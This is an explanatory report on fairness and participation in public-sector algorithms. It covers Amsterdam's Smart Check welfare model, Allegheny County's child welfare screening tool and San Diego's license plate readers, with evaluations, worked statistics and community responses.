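Smart Check did not use applicants' nationality to score them, but the city needed it to compare wrongful flags by nationality and find out whether the score was fair. Leaving a characteristic out of a model does not make the model neutral, as the first test showed, because other features can carry the same information.

Dutch people have good reason to distrust an office that holds such data. Çapkurt reports that the national model for child care and rent benefits could select people for investigation partly on their nationality, and that the Dutch privacy regulator found the model's processing of second nationalities unlawful. Data on nationality can help to reveal discrimination or to carry it out, depending on who uses it.

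Amsterdam's welfare department says it doesn't ask for or record religion or origin, so that this information can't influence decisions. This also means it can't test for bias on those grounds. It can compare applicants by nationality and, according to the Algorithm Register, by country of birth. An applicant born in Amsterdam to Moroccan parents, with only a Dutch passport, counts as Dutch by both measures. Children of migrants were among the main victims of the benefits scandal, and a test like Amsterdam's could miss discrimination against them entirely. The UWV study avoided this problem by sorting people by surname, a crude method that misclassifies anyone who took a spouse's name.

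Data Values Digest's *How to build data justice into AI systems* describes the risks of collecting demographic data for fairness tests. A form that offers only two genders will hide any bias against people who fit neither. An organization may reuse the data for a purpose nobody agreed to, or leak it. These harms fall mostly on the people the test is supposed to protect. The article recommends letting people choose how the data describes them, working out with them what fairness should mean, asking for consent they can understand and withdraw, and giving most weight to the groups at greatest risk.

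These are sensible rules for a company that screens job applications, but they fit a welfare office less well. If people can decline to state their background, those with the most to fear will probably decline first, and the test will lose the cases it most needs. If they can't decline, they are again giving up data to meet basic needs. A city could reduce the problem by having a statistics office hold the sensitive records separately and return only totals, though applicants would still have to trust it to keep those records separate.

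European privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving Lighthouse Reports individual records, so the journalists wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned aggregate results, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city could in theory have invented the numbers, although the journalists saw no sign of it. It did fail to reproduce some of its own earlier results exactly. The audit was still valuable because outsiders rarely get to examine such systems. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, finds comparatively few independent evaluations of AI systems that governments use for employment and welfare.

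Acting on De Zwart's warning about overlapping groups would require even more data. Dividing the pilot's applicants by gender, Dutch nationality, parenthood and whether they were under 30 would produce 16 groups with about 99 applications each. Smart Check would have flagged about 25 people per group, perhaps a dozen of them wrongly. That is too few to compare, so a city that wanted to protect young migrant mothers would first have to run the model on many more people.

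### Proposals since the pilot

Bodaar says that Amsterdam will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The debate continues elsewhere in the Netherlands. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie TUe* (2026) describes a series of guides that public bodies have written on preventing bias in algorithms, including Amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* of 2022. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organization that checks such systems for ministries, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions. Van Trigt (2026) reported in a Dutch public administration magazine that Amnesty International called in June 2026 for a ban on risk profiling by government and asked public bodies to stop using it immediately.

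Bits of Freedom is also campaigning against government profiling. It invited people who had experienced discrimination or profiling by the government to an event in Amsterdam in August, where they could share their experiences in creative ways (*Open Kaart Overheid*, 2026). The event is closer to participatory research than anything the city did with Smart Check, though such an invitation will mostly attract people who already have a complaint.

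De Zwart has suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. This would address the Participation Council's complaint that the city is tackling the wrong problem, and anyone flagged by mistake would get a letter rather than a home visit.

The Dutch national benefits agency has used an algorithm with a similar purpose since 2022. It finds parents who may have to repay a lot of child care benefit, so that the agency can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the agency still uses the algorithm despite criticism from the national Court of Audit, and has not entered it in the public register. In 2025 the auditors worried that the agency could use what parents told their advisers for fraud control,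 because staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. If a mother told her adviser that her partner had moved back in, for example, the investigators might have seen it too.

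## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania

In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, records of the help a parent gets from the county can later count toward a decision to investigate her. Since August 2016, the county's Department of Human Services has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that scores families after someone reports them for suspected neglect. Researchers, including the tool's developers, found that it narrowed the gap in investigation rates between Black and white families. When another team asked parents and caseworkers about such tools, most opposed them.

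### From a phone call to a score

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. For other reports, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, a call screener recommends whether anyone should visit the family, and a supervisor approves the decision. A teacher's call about a six-year-old who keeps arriving at school hungry would be screened this way.

The screener lists everyone in the household, checks their names against the county's data warehouse and runs the tool. The warehouse links 21 sources, including child protection, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and jail bookings, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). Each child in the home gets a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest.

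Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes two exceptions. If the highest score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. If the highest score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is to dismiss the report. Supervisors can overrule both defaults and regularly do.

The score estimates how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years. The developers built the model from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, using 800 features from the county's records. Race is not one of the predictors. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again, but the developers dropped that prediction because a repeat report can reflect things other than serious abuse.

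Screening was a real problem for the county because screeners had too little time to read the records they could already look up, and little guidance on how to weigh them. According to DHS, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. If "risk" here means the tool's own estimate, this comparison makes the tool look somewhat better than it should.

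The tool is better than guessing, but not very accurate. *Better Together?* (2025), a study of a similar tool in Colorado, cites a county report that puts the Allegheny model's AUC at 0.72. This means that about 72% of the time, a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed from home has a higher score than a randomly chosen child whom it did not, compared with 50% if the scores were random.

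### Why people who use public services look riskier

Two mothers in the county might both be treated for depression, one at a clinic the county pays for and the other by a therapist through her employer's insurance. If both are reported to child welfare, the county's data warehouse will have a record of only the first mother's treatment.

Suppose 1,000 families are reported, and a court would remove a child from 12% of those with a parent in treatment and 6% of the others. The model can't distinguish the 100 families with a privately treated parent from the 800 with no parent in treatment, so it assigns both groups their combined average removal rate, (12 + 48) ÷ 900 = 6.7%.

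| Parent's treatment | Families | True risk | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for by the county | 100 | 12% | 12% |
| Paid for privately | 100 | 12% | 6.7% |
| None | 800 | 6% | 6.7% |

The estimate for the mother at the county clinic is accurate, but she can still complain that another family with the same risk gets a much lower score because it has more money. Comparing error rates by race would reveal this only indirectly, if Black and white parents had private insurance at different rates. Comparing publicly and privately treated parents would reveal it directly, but the county can't do that because it has no record of which parents were treated privately.

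In 2023, the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group published *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool. They argued that the developers' technical choices were policy choices. The MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups, lists three of the problems they found: risk by association, overcollection of data, and no way to amend past data. For example, a parent who recovered from addiction years ago can't have her treatment removed from the calculation.

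Risk by association comes partly from using data on everyone named in a report, and partly from showing only the highest score. If each child has a 10% chance of scoring 18 or more, independently of any siblings, a family with one child has a 10% chance of triggering the high-risk protocol, and a family with four has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴). The real difference is smaller because siblings share most of their data. But reports about Black children tend to involve more children, so showing only the highest score could widen the racial gap even if individual Black and white children had identical scores.

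The developers defend the use of public records by saying that the records make the predictions more accurate. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who built the tool with Rhema Vaithianathan, told the ABA Journal that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, computerized or manual, that ignores parents' mental health and substance use. This is a good reason to consider the information relevant, but it doesn't explain why the county should count it against only one of the two mothers.

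ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* describes the case of Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who took their seven-month-old daughter to the emergency room in fall 2021 on their doctor's advice because she was refusing her bottles and seemed dehydrated. She recovered, but the county took her into custody. Lauren has an attention disorder that can affect her memory, and Andrew has lasting damage from a stroke. According to their lawyer, Robin Frank, a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk."

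DHS says investigators and caseworkers never see the score. The caseworker may have been guessing, or the rule may have failed, and the Hackneys have no easy way to find out. An ACLU lawyer said the organization knew of no agency that tells parents their score. Frank filed a disability discrimination complaint and says the US Justice Department, which declined to comment, opened an investigation in February 2023. Nearly two years after the case began, the Hackneys were seeing their daughter twice a week and still waiting to get her back. The tool can influence only the first decision, whether to investigate, so their story doesn't show that it caused the removal.

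### Investigations before and after the tool

The county hired Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University to evaluate the tool. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), they counted a decision to investigate as accurate if it led to further action, and a decision to dismiss as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Their second evaluation compared about 31,000 children reported before the county began using the tool with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. For some outcomes, they used abuse reports as a comparison, because the county must investigate all of them whatever the score.

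The share of neglect reports that led to an investigation rose by 2 percentage points, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024). The county investigated fewer low-risk children and substantially more high-risk ones, as it had intended. It opened cases after an investigation 20% less often, but that rate also fell 18% for abuse reports, so the tool was probably not the main reason.

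The racial gap in investigations shrank by 32% and the gap in removals disappeared, but neither change was statistically significant. The gap in opened cases shrank by 92%, which was statistically significant. The later period included the first year of the pandemic, which the evaluators said made their work harder.

A more detailed study, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), uses 79,725 neglect reports from January 2010 to September 2019 to measure how the Black–white gap changed when the county introduced the tool. Anything that affected both groups equally cancels out, so the method works as long as nothing else changed the gap at the same time. Two of the three authors disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county.

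Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among reports with the highest scores, the gap fell by 65%, probably because the default was to investigate them, which left less room for individual judgment. In the yearly estimates, the overall gap fell sharply when the county introduced the tool and then grew again, and the reduction lasted only among high-risk reports.

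The gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 percentage points, or 48%, but the drop was statistically significant only at the 10% level. In its 2024 summary, DHS quotes a 73% reduction, a figure taken from a 2023 draft that measured removals only among investigated reports.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also report what they call false positive rates, but these are false positive shares because they divide by all reports. Under one definition, an investigation is a false positive if no child was removed within six months after it. Under the other, it is a false positive if it substantiated no allegation.

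| Share of all neglect reports | White, before / after | Black, before / after | Gap, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated, no child removed | 37.0% / 35.6% | 42.8% / 41.2% | 5.8 / 5.6 points |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | 21.7% / 17.8% | 24.8% / 20.2% | 3.1 / 2.4 points |
| Dismissed, but a child later removed | 1.5% / 1.2% | 3.0% / 2.7% | 1.5 / 1.5 points |

All three kinds of error became less common for both groups, which is good evidence for the tool. For abuse reports, which the tool doesn't affect, the two kinds of false positive became more common over the same period. But the 5.6-point racial gap in investigations that ended without a removal hardly changed. A Black parent who mainly fears an unnecessary visit would learn more from that gap than from the 31% reduction that favors the county.

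### What the screeners contributed

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion in 2022. They compared screeners' actual decisions with those the county would have made by following the score automatically. The score alone would have produced a 20-point racial gap in investigations, which the screeners reduced to 9 points. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this as workers correcting the tool's bias by overriding it.

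Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to work without people. But the two studies' results are roughly consistent, although their samples differed. Screeners without the tool had a gap of about 11 points, the tool without screeners would have had a gap of 20, and the two together produced a gap of 8 or 9. These results suggest that a county that copied the tool and discouraged its staff from disagreeing with it could end up with a wider gap than it started with.

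Allegheny's screeners sometimes disagreed with the tool. *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) examined the tool's early use and, according to DHS, found that supervisors overrode about a quarter of the mandatory investigations. During the first year, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compares the screeners' decisions with both the displayed scores and the correct ones, which nobody had seen. The decisions matched the correct scores better, so the screeners must have been relying on other information.

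Screeners interviewed by Anna Kawakami and colleagues didn't know which data the county's screening tool used or how much each item counted. Some reran it with slightly different entries to find out, and some felt pressure to follow it. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analyzed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. They rarely changed a decision to match a score, but showed no objection in principle to using one.

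### Predicting harm or predicting the agency

All these figures are based on the assumption that a removal proves a child was in danger. A removal is also a decision by the child protection system, and Sarah Morris, a Denver lawyer who works with an office that represents parents, told the ABA Journal that such a tool is "processing its own process". If the agency removed children too readily from poor families in 2012, a model trained on those removals will give poor families high scores. This can create a feedback loop, because high scores lead to more investigations, some investigations end in removals, and the next version of the model is trained on those removals.

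The county has weakened this loop by hiding the score from investigators, so they can't remove a child because of it. But the loop remains in part, because the score still affects which reports are investigated and a child can't be removed without an investigation. Developers can test for the problem by comparing scores with an outcome the agency doesn't decide. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) includes an external validation of this kind, using hospital records of injuries.

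A trial in Larimer County, Colorado, offers better evidence. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills randomly varied whether child protection workers could see the score from a similar tool. When they could, fewer children went to the hospital with injuries. The results suggested that the score helped by freeing workers to concentrate on other details of the report. This is the strongest reason to think such tools protect children. However, Larimer's child protection system deals with few Black families, and its tool never made investigation the default.

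### What parents and caseworkers said

In 2018, Toi Āria, a design research group in New Zealand, ran workshops in the United States with two American universities and Auckland University of Technology, where Vaithianathan works. Toi Āria reports 83 participants, including families involved in the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers. The researchers presented them with scenarios about specific design choices in a predictive model that an agency was developing. Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) published the results in *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*. Both lead developers of the Allegheny tool co-wrote the paper.

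Participants were uncomfortable with algorithms largely because they already distrusted the child welfare system. The researchers proposed more transparency and better communication. These changes would help parents who misunderstand the tool but would do little for those who understand it and distrust the agency that will act on the score.

Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked whether agencies should use predictive models at all. They worked independently of any agency and held seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen participants said they were parents affected by the system, and 20 had worked for a child welfare agency or trained in child social work, with some overlap. Most were Black or Latina women in New York or California, so the study doesn't show what people in Allegheny County think of their tool.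 Each workshop began with ten minutes of background and two diagrams, one showing where agencies use the models and the other how developers train them.

Of the 32 people who answered the survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Only one trusted child protection agencies to make unbiased decisions. One mother said that she had called a domestic violence hotline for help, and that the agency had then investigated her and removed her child. Another parent described communities that "hide in their struggles" instead of asking for what they need. A third had gone on welfare after her partner left and resented being stigmatized for surviving this way.

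The harm these people described comes from data collection, much like the harm to patients who skip prenatal care to avoid a clinic's questions. Their fear also makes the data less accurate, because the tool misses problems that families hide. The Larimer trial couldn't measure this harm because every family in it had already come to the agency's attention.

Several participants thought researchers were studying the wrong people. A former foster child who now runs a private agency said six open cases show that the system failed to help a family six times. She wanted agencies to use such records to evaluate themselves. Others suggested a tool that would show teachers and doctors when *not* to report a family, or direct them to a service that could help. Some wanted to give families the money spent on models, and some wanted to abolish the child welfare system. A few supported predictive models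 as a way to reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were under way.

DHS reviewed the study and wrote that the participants' concerns "did not appear justified". It pointed out that nobody had shown the participants the evidence on racial gaps, and that some of their comments were about child welfare in general. Both points are fair, and the evidence might well have changed the mind of someone who believed the tool had widened racial gaps in Allegheny. But it doesn't address the concern of the mother who called the hotline. One participant, a doctoral student who studies public algorithms, had already said that a racial gap could shrink while individual families suffered more.

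### The tool in 2026

Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes the tool as in use. Oregon dropped a similar tool in 2022, but the federal government is encouraging other states to adopt such tools, according to StateScoop. FREOPP, a think tank, recommends Allegheny as an example to follow and associates the tool with a 23% fall in child deaths and near-deaths. Such events are rare, so their number can change a lot from year to year, and the county changed other policies in the same period.

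One of those changes comes close to what the workshop participants wanted. Families used to get most services only after the county opened a case. Since 2023, DHS has offered transportation, household goods and support at home during an investigation. In the 2024–25 fiscal year, 1,759 families received this help and 78% avoided a case, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025). Many might have avoided one anyway, and families still get this help only after someone reports them.

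The county also has a voluntary program called Hello Baby, which uses a separate predictive model to find families with young children who might benefit from support. *AI Mismatches* (2025) compares the two models and concludes that the Hello Baby model needs only moderate accuracy to be useful, because its mistakes do much less harm than a mistaken investigation. Some of Stapleton's participants had asked for this use of prediction. Others expected it to expand surveillance, and whether it does depends largely on what else the county does with the program's records.

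DHS expects neglect reports to rise by 20–30% within a year of federal cuts to food assistance and Medicaid. The cuts could also distort the score. If a mother loses Medicaid and stops going to the clinic, she will have no new treatment records, so the score may be based on less information about her just as her situation gets worse.

### Who could say no

The county says the tool's development included community engagement and an independent ethical review. The reviewers found the tool ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. But the county's 2014 request for proposals had already specified predictive modeling, so anyone who joined the discussion later was responding to an existing plan.

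| | 2018 workshops | Stapleton's workshops | Campaign in St. Paul, Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the question | Researchers, including the Allegheny tool's developers | University researchers, after consulting parents | Parents and teachers |
| What people could discuss | Design choices in a model | Whether to use such models | Whether to use an algorithm that would rate children's risk of entering juvenile justice |
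| Could they stop it? | No | No | Yes, they blocked it |

The St. Paul group did more organizing than research, but it had a power that neither set of workshop participants did. Groups led by affected families also tend to ask different questions. For example, JMacForFamilies, an advocacy group in New York, has campaigned for a law that would require the state to collect data on the people who report families.

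Professionals received most of the money and credit. Allegheny County paid Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein to build its tool. Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that they get academic credit for their participants' ideas. One participant suspected that the inventors of predictive models were running the workshops to prepare answers to their critics. The suspicion was wrong but plausible, because Alexandra Chouldechova, one of Stapleton's co-authors, had also worked with the developers on the 2018 workshops.

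Mona Sloane and co-authors argue that participation is not a "design fix" for machine learning. An agency can invite people to comment on a model, change a few variables and then present the result as something the community helped make. Abeba Birhane and co-authors similarly warn about co-optation, and argue that participation means little unless it gives people some real power. Even Amsterdam's Participation Council, which could walk out, had very little power by this standard.

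One reply is that people without a veto can still improve a system. DHS says it has changed its screening policies partly because of suggestions from frontline staff, and a family spared a needless investigation benefits even if no one had the power to cancel the tool. Another is that it matters who holds the veto, because parents under investigation have an obvious interest in fewer investigations, while a neglected child may need one. Stapleton and colleagues excluded anyone under 18 and recruited few people who had been in foster care.

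However, people who grew up in foster care would not necessarily side with the agency. Defector's *New York's Use Of AI For Family Policing* (2026) opens with Davene Roseborough, who lived in several foster homes with locks on the refrigerators. These replies make it hard to argue that a workshop of 35 people should decide, but they don't justify leaving the decision to the department that bought the tool. An elected council could hear from parents, former foster children and pediatricians before the county decided whether to sign a contract.

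### Residents in the analysis: FAIR2 Data Chats

Researchers in northeast Ohio have tried to bring residents' knowledge into the statistics. Under the FAIR principles, scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR2 adds four steps for data about people: *frame* the data with history and community knowledge, *articulate* the assumptions, *identify* bias, and *report* back. In a FAIR2 Data Chat, two or three researchers share a meal with four to nine people whose experiences the records describe, and they go through charts of the data together.

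One chat was about homelessness among young adults. All seven participants had used homeless services in the past four years and now had housing. They received a $60 gift card for a two-hour session and $50 for a one-hour follow-up. The researchers showed them that about 30% of the young people in the local records appeared in school data but not in the homeless services database, and asked why someone might stay out of that database. Participants described fights in shelters, stigma and not wanting to be "in the system", and one had slept in a car for three years.

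This mattered because the researchers were using multiple systems estimation, which estimates the size of a hidden population from the overlap between several lists. The simplest version multiplies the lengths of two lists and divides by the number of people on both. The method assumes that everyone is equally likely to appear on a list, and the participants had just explained why that was false.

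Suppose a city has 100 homeless young people who are willing to use services and 100 who avoid them. Each of two lists independently includes 80% of the first group and 20% of the second.

| | On list A | On list B | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 80 | 80 | 64 | 80 × 80 ÷ 64 = 100 |
| Avoiding | 20 | 20 | 4 | 20 × 20 ÷ 4 = 100 |
| Everyone together | 100 | 100 | 68 | 100 × 100 ÷ 68 ≈ 147 |

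An analyst who treats everyone alike misses 53 of the 200 people, while one who estimates the two groups separately finds them all. After the conversation, the Ohio researchers made separate estimates by age group, race and gender identity. These categories are an imperfect substitute for fear of shelters, which no database records, but people within each group are probably more alike than people in general.

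The seven participants showed that the assumption was wrong, but they were too few to show by how much. Their input changed the analysis but not the shelters, where they wanted counseling referrals from staff during intake and separate spaces for young people and for parents with children. The researchers had no authority to make those changes. They had also chosen the topic and prepared the questions, so the participants influenced the answer more than the choice of questions.

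A similar meeting in Allegheny County could start by discussing the two mothers in treatment for depression. Parents could probably explain who pays for treatment privately, who has stopped going to the clinic, and which records are out of date. Analysts could use this to test how much scores change when they leave out treatment records or count only recent ones. They still couldn't get the private therapist's files, and few parents would want them to.

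## License plate readers in San Diego

In November 2026, the San Diego City Council voted to shut off about 500 cameras that read license plates. The cameras recorded where people had driven but, unlike the models in Amsterdam and Allegheny County, didn't score anyone or predict what people would do. Opponents objected mainly to the database of these records and to how many people might search it.

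### What the readers recorded

An automated license plate reader photographs cars and uses software to convert each plate number to text. According to the San Diego Police Department's *2025 Annual Surveillance Report*, the city's readers photographed rear plates from streetlights. Each record included the plate number, date, time and location, and sometimes the car's make, model and color. Flock Safety, a company based in Atlanta, ran the system for the police.

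The software compared each plate with a hotlist of stolen cars, stolen plates and wanted vehicles, and alerted officers to any match. It also kept every record for up to 30 days, or longer if it became evidence, so that detectives could look up where a car had been. A commuter who passed three cameras a day would have had about 90 records in the system at any time, and very few records ever interested the police. Flock Safety's public statistics page, *San Diego CA PD*, at one point listed 2,910,808 vehicles detected in the previous 30 days and 9,349 hotlist hits, or about one hit for every 311 vehicles.

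Only authorized San Diego police staff could search the database directly. Other California agencies had to ask them to run a search, and 36 agencies made 474 such requests in 2025. But Flock also lets its customers share records with one another, so that one officer's search covers many departments' cameras. San Diego's policy prohibited this sharing, but the setting was on when the system started. The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report* (2025) says that between December 29, 2023, and January 17, 2024, other California agencies' searches included San Diego's cameras 12,914 times. (Its daily figures add up to 12,814.) At most 41 cameras were running, and Flock corrected the setting on the day police reported it. Police left the episode out of their first annual report on the readers, which they said was a mistake, and told the council about it in June 2025.

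A department's policy also does little to limit what happens to search results once another agency has them. San Diego ran 55 of its 2025 searches for police in neighboring El Cajon. Tamrat reports that El Cajon refused the state attorney general's request to stop sharing its own plate data with other states. There is no evidence that El Cajon passed on San Diego's results, but San Diego might never have found out if it had.

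### Streetlights with cameras

The dispute started with an earlier set of cameras. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, reports that the city agreed about a decade ago to spend $30 million on "smart" streetlights. The Sustainability Department promoted them as a way to track traffic and find free parking. Police took more than a year to realize that the lights had cameras, and in 2018 they began using the footage to solve crimes, including a fatal shooting at a restaurant. The footage later helped convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man.

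Khalid Alexander, a community organizer, heard about the cameras in July 2019. Irani and Alexander (2021) recall in *The Oversight Bloc* that he went to a public forum on the streetlights and found only the presenters there. He called organizers who worked with immigrants and homeless people, as well as the Tech Workers Coalition, a group of technology employees. They filled the next forum a month later, and about 30 groups soon formed the TRUST SD (Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology San Diego) Coalition.

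The coalition wanted the city to stop using the streetlight cameras, release records about them, and pass a law covering all surveillance technology. Its members drafted the law, adapting ordinances from Oakland and Seattle. City departments would have to write a use policy and an impact report and get the council's approval before adopting a surveillance tool. The draft also created a Privacy Advisory Board with seats for technical experts and for groups that serve heavily surveilled communities. According to Gizmodo, the council would also review each technology every year after approving it.

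The mayor ordered the cameras turned off in September 2020, after the council had refused to fund them during the pandemic, and the council unanimously approved the ordinance that November. But the cameras kept recording because Ubicquia, a company that had acquired the streetlight network, refused to stop. The city no longer had access to the video, and in one case police removed a camera and its hard drive to get the footage.

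In 2023 police proposed 500 new streetlight cameras, this time with plate readers. Ubicquia would supply the equipment, and Flock's contract was an addendum to Ubicquia's. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board members at the June meeting voted unanimously to recommend rejecting the proposal, according to OB Rag (2023), though two members who had drafted a favorable opinion didn't attend. The board's draft, *San Diego Police Department Proposal to Acquire Smart Streetlights*, complained that police had not supplied critical information the ordinance required. The city went ahead with the readers anyway. In 2024 it also weakened the ordinance by exempting some police technologies from review.

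### How the coalition did its research

Coalition members did research to win votes, largely by reading documents. Through records requests, they learned that the city had paid for the first streetlights with federal grants meant for low-income neighborhoods and had considered making money from the data. A member with experience of AI contracts read the city's agreement with General Electric, which made the lights, and found that the company owned the data. A city staffer called the coalition's findings "insane lies", but anyone could check the contract.

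Public meetings were useful too. At one forum, a police officer said that the cameras didn't record private property. A computer engineer in the coalition knew to question this, as most residents wouldn't have, and the officer conceded that the cameras did record it and that software removed it afterwards.

Lilly Irani, a professor at the University of California San Diego who studies the ethics of technology, took part as a member and sat on the steering committee. The UC San Diego Design Lab's *San Diego council committee unanimously approves ordinances targeting surveillance technology* says that she helped draft the legislation. In 2020 she held a hackathon with students to show the council what surveillance the streetlights made possible. The students found instead that the lights didn't produce the planning data the city had paid for. This was probably more useful to the campaign, since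 it gave council members who didn't care about surveillance a reason to cut the budget.

Irani has also published academic work on the campaign, so she has a professional as well as a political stake in it. *The Oversight Bloc* is the organizers' account of a victory, so its explanation of why they won warrants more caution than its description of what the documents contained. The coalition's work resembles participatory action research, but its main purpose was to win the ordinance.

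Members' experience shaped the first list of harms. Alexander remembered the arrests of 33 Black and brown men who, by his account, faced gang charges only because they were in a police database. Refugee advocates worried about cameras near mosques, and border activists worried about deportation. Most of these harms were predictions about what police might do with the streetlights. Secrecy was a harm that had already occurred, because council members had approved the lights without discussing them in public.

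Critics raised more objections after the readers were installed. Castañares reports that Irani and two other advocates sued the city because police had used surveillance systems at the Pride parade and Comic-Con without disclosing the locations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) cited errors, chilled speech, risks to people seeking reproductive or transgender health care, and a cost of more than $3.5 million in one year. The cost figure is correct for 2024, but it includes a one-time installation fee of $1.5 million and covers the streetlights' video cameras as well as the readers. The normal charge was about $2 million a year.

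Immigration enforcement became the most prominent concern. California law bars sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, but police ran 53 searches for federal agencies and task forces in 2025, most of them for drug investigations. Three were for Homeland Security Investigations, in two human trafficking cases and one case involving crimes against children. Police stopped running searches for federal agencies in May, after guidance from the state's justice department, but later ran a search for an Arizona department. They say they have never shared Flock data for immigration enforcement, and no documented search shows otherwise.

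Anyone outside the system would find this hard to confirm. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) explains that the logs available to police probably covered only their own part of the system, and that there was "no practical independent way" to confirm who else had access. The board asked for a written attestation from Flock. Police included one in their next annual report, but it relies on the company's word alone.

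### What a fairness analysis could measure

A statistician could start by studying misread plates. Police received 114,172 hotlist alerts in 2025. If 1% were misreads, that would be about 1,140 false alerts. She could calculate the false discovery rate if officers recorded whether each plate matched the hotlist. To compare racial groups, she would also have to link alerts to records of the stops that followed, because the readers don't record who is driving.

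The San Diego Police Department's draft *Second Modified Surveillance Use Policy* (2026) requires officers to look at the plate themselves and check it against a national database before acting. Looking at the plate should catch most misreads. But neither check would help a driver who has recovered her stolen car if it is still listed in the database. Her case also wouldn't count as a misread, because the camera would have read her plate correctly.

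Camera placement is easier to measure. Tamrat reproduces a police map on which the cameras are densest in Council Districts 4, 8 and 9. If the nine districts shared 500 cameras equally, each would have about 56. Police could reply, as they did in Detroit, that cameras should go where crime is, and a statistician could adjust for reported crime. The map still wouldn't show whose movements the cameras recorded, because people drive through districts where they don't live.

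License plate readers might do well when judged by how often police stop people from different groups. Police argue that the technology reduces unnecessary contact with the public by letting them rely on verified information instead of broad patrols. This is plausible because a plate match doesn't depend on what the driver looks like, but the annual report includes no before-and-after count of stops to support it.

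The incident that caused the most anger in 2026 involved police internal affairs staff, who used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship, according to NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026). In the fuller account, the department was investigating the officer, though some summaries describe the incident as an officer misusing the cameras to follow a victim. Nothing suggests that the software made a mistake, and the incident could have happened even if the readers had passed every test, with no misreads, evenly spread cameras and no racial gap in stops.

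The department said its policy allowed such searches and that it had used the readers in six misconduct investigations. The draft policy partly supports the first claim, since it prohibits viewing data without "investigative or administrative need". The weekly audits might not have caught a problem, because they check mainly that each search has a valid case number, which an internal investigation could supply.

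The harm here came from collecting the data. The woman's movements were available because the city had recorded everyone's, and a more accurate reader would only have made her easier to follow. The objections about secrecy, outside access and cost would still apply even if the readers scored perfectly on a fairness test.

Police can reasonably answer that most people lose very little, because nobody looks at the vast majority of records before the system deletes them. Homayra Yusufi of PANA, a coalition member that works with immigrants and refugees, spoke after the vote of "the fear that it incited" in immigrant communities. Nobody has measured how many people stopped driving to a clinic or a mosque because of the cameras, but anyone who did suffered a real loss, even if no one searched for them.

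### Did the readers reduce crime?

Police defend the license plate readers mostly by citing individual investigations, though the annual figures are also substantial. In September 2025, officers put an assault suspect's car on the hotlist and received an alert 90 minutes later, which led to an arrest. In another investigation, detectives used stored records to disprove the alibi of a man suspected of a series of sexual batteries.

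| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | More than 140,000 | More than 244,000 |
| Cases in which readers played a key role | 294 | 361 |
| Arrests | 208 | 269 |
| Stolen vehicles recovered | 223 | 259 |
| Homicide cases assisted | About a third of 35 | 9 of 28 |

Police say that they count a case only when the readers significantly affected its outcome, and that four of the 2024 homicides would have gone unsolved without the readers. The stolen property recovered in 2025 was worth about $3.2 million, more than the combined annual fee for the readers and video cameras, although some of the cars would have been recovered without the readers.

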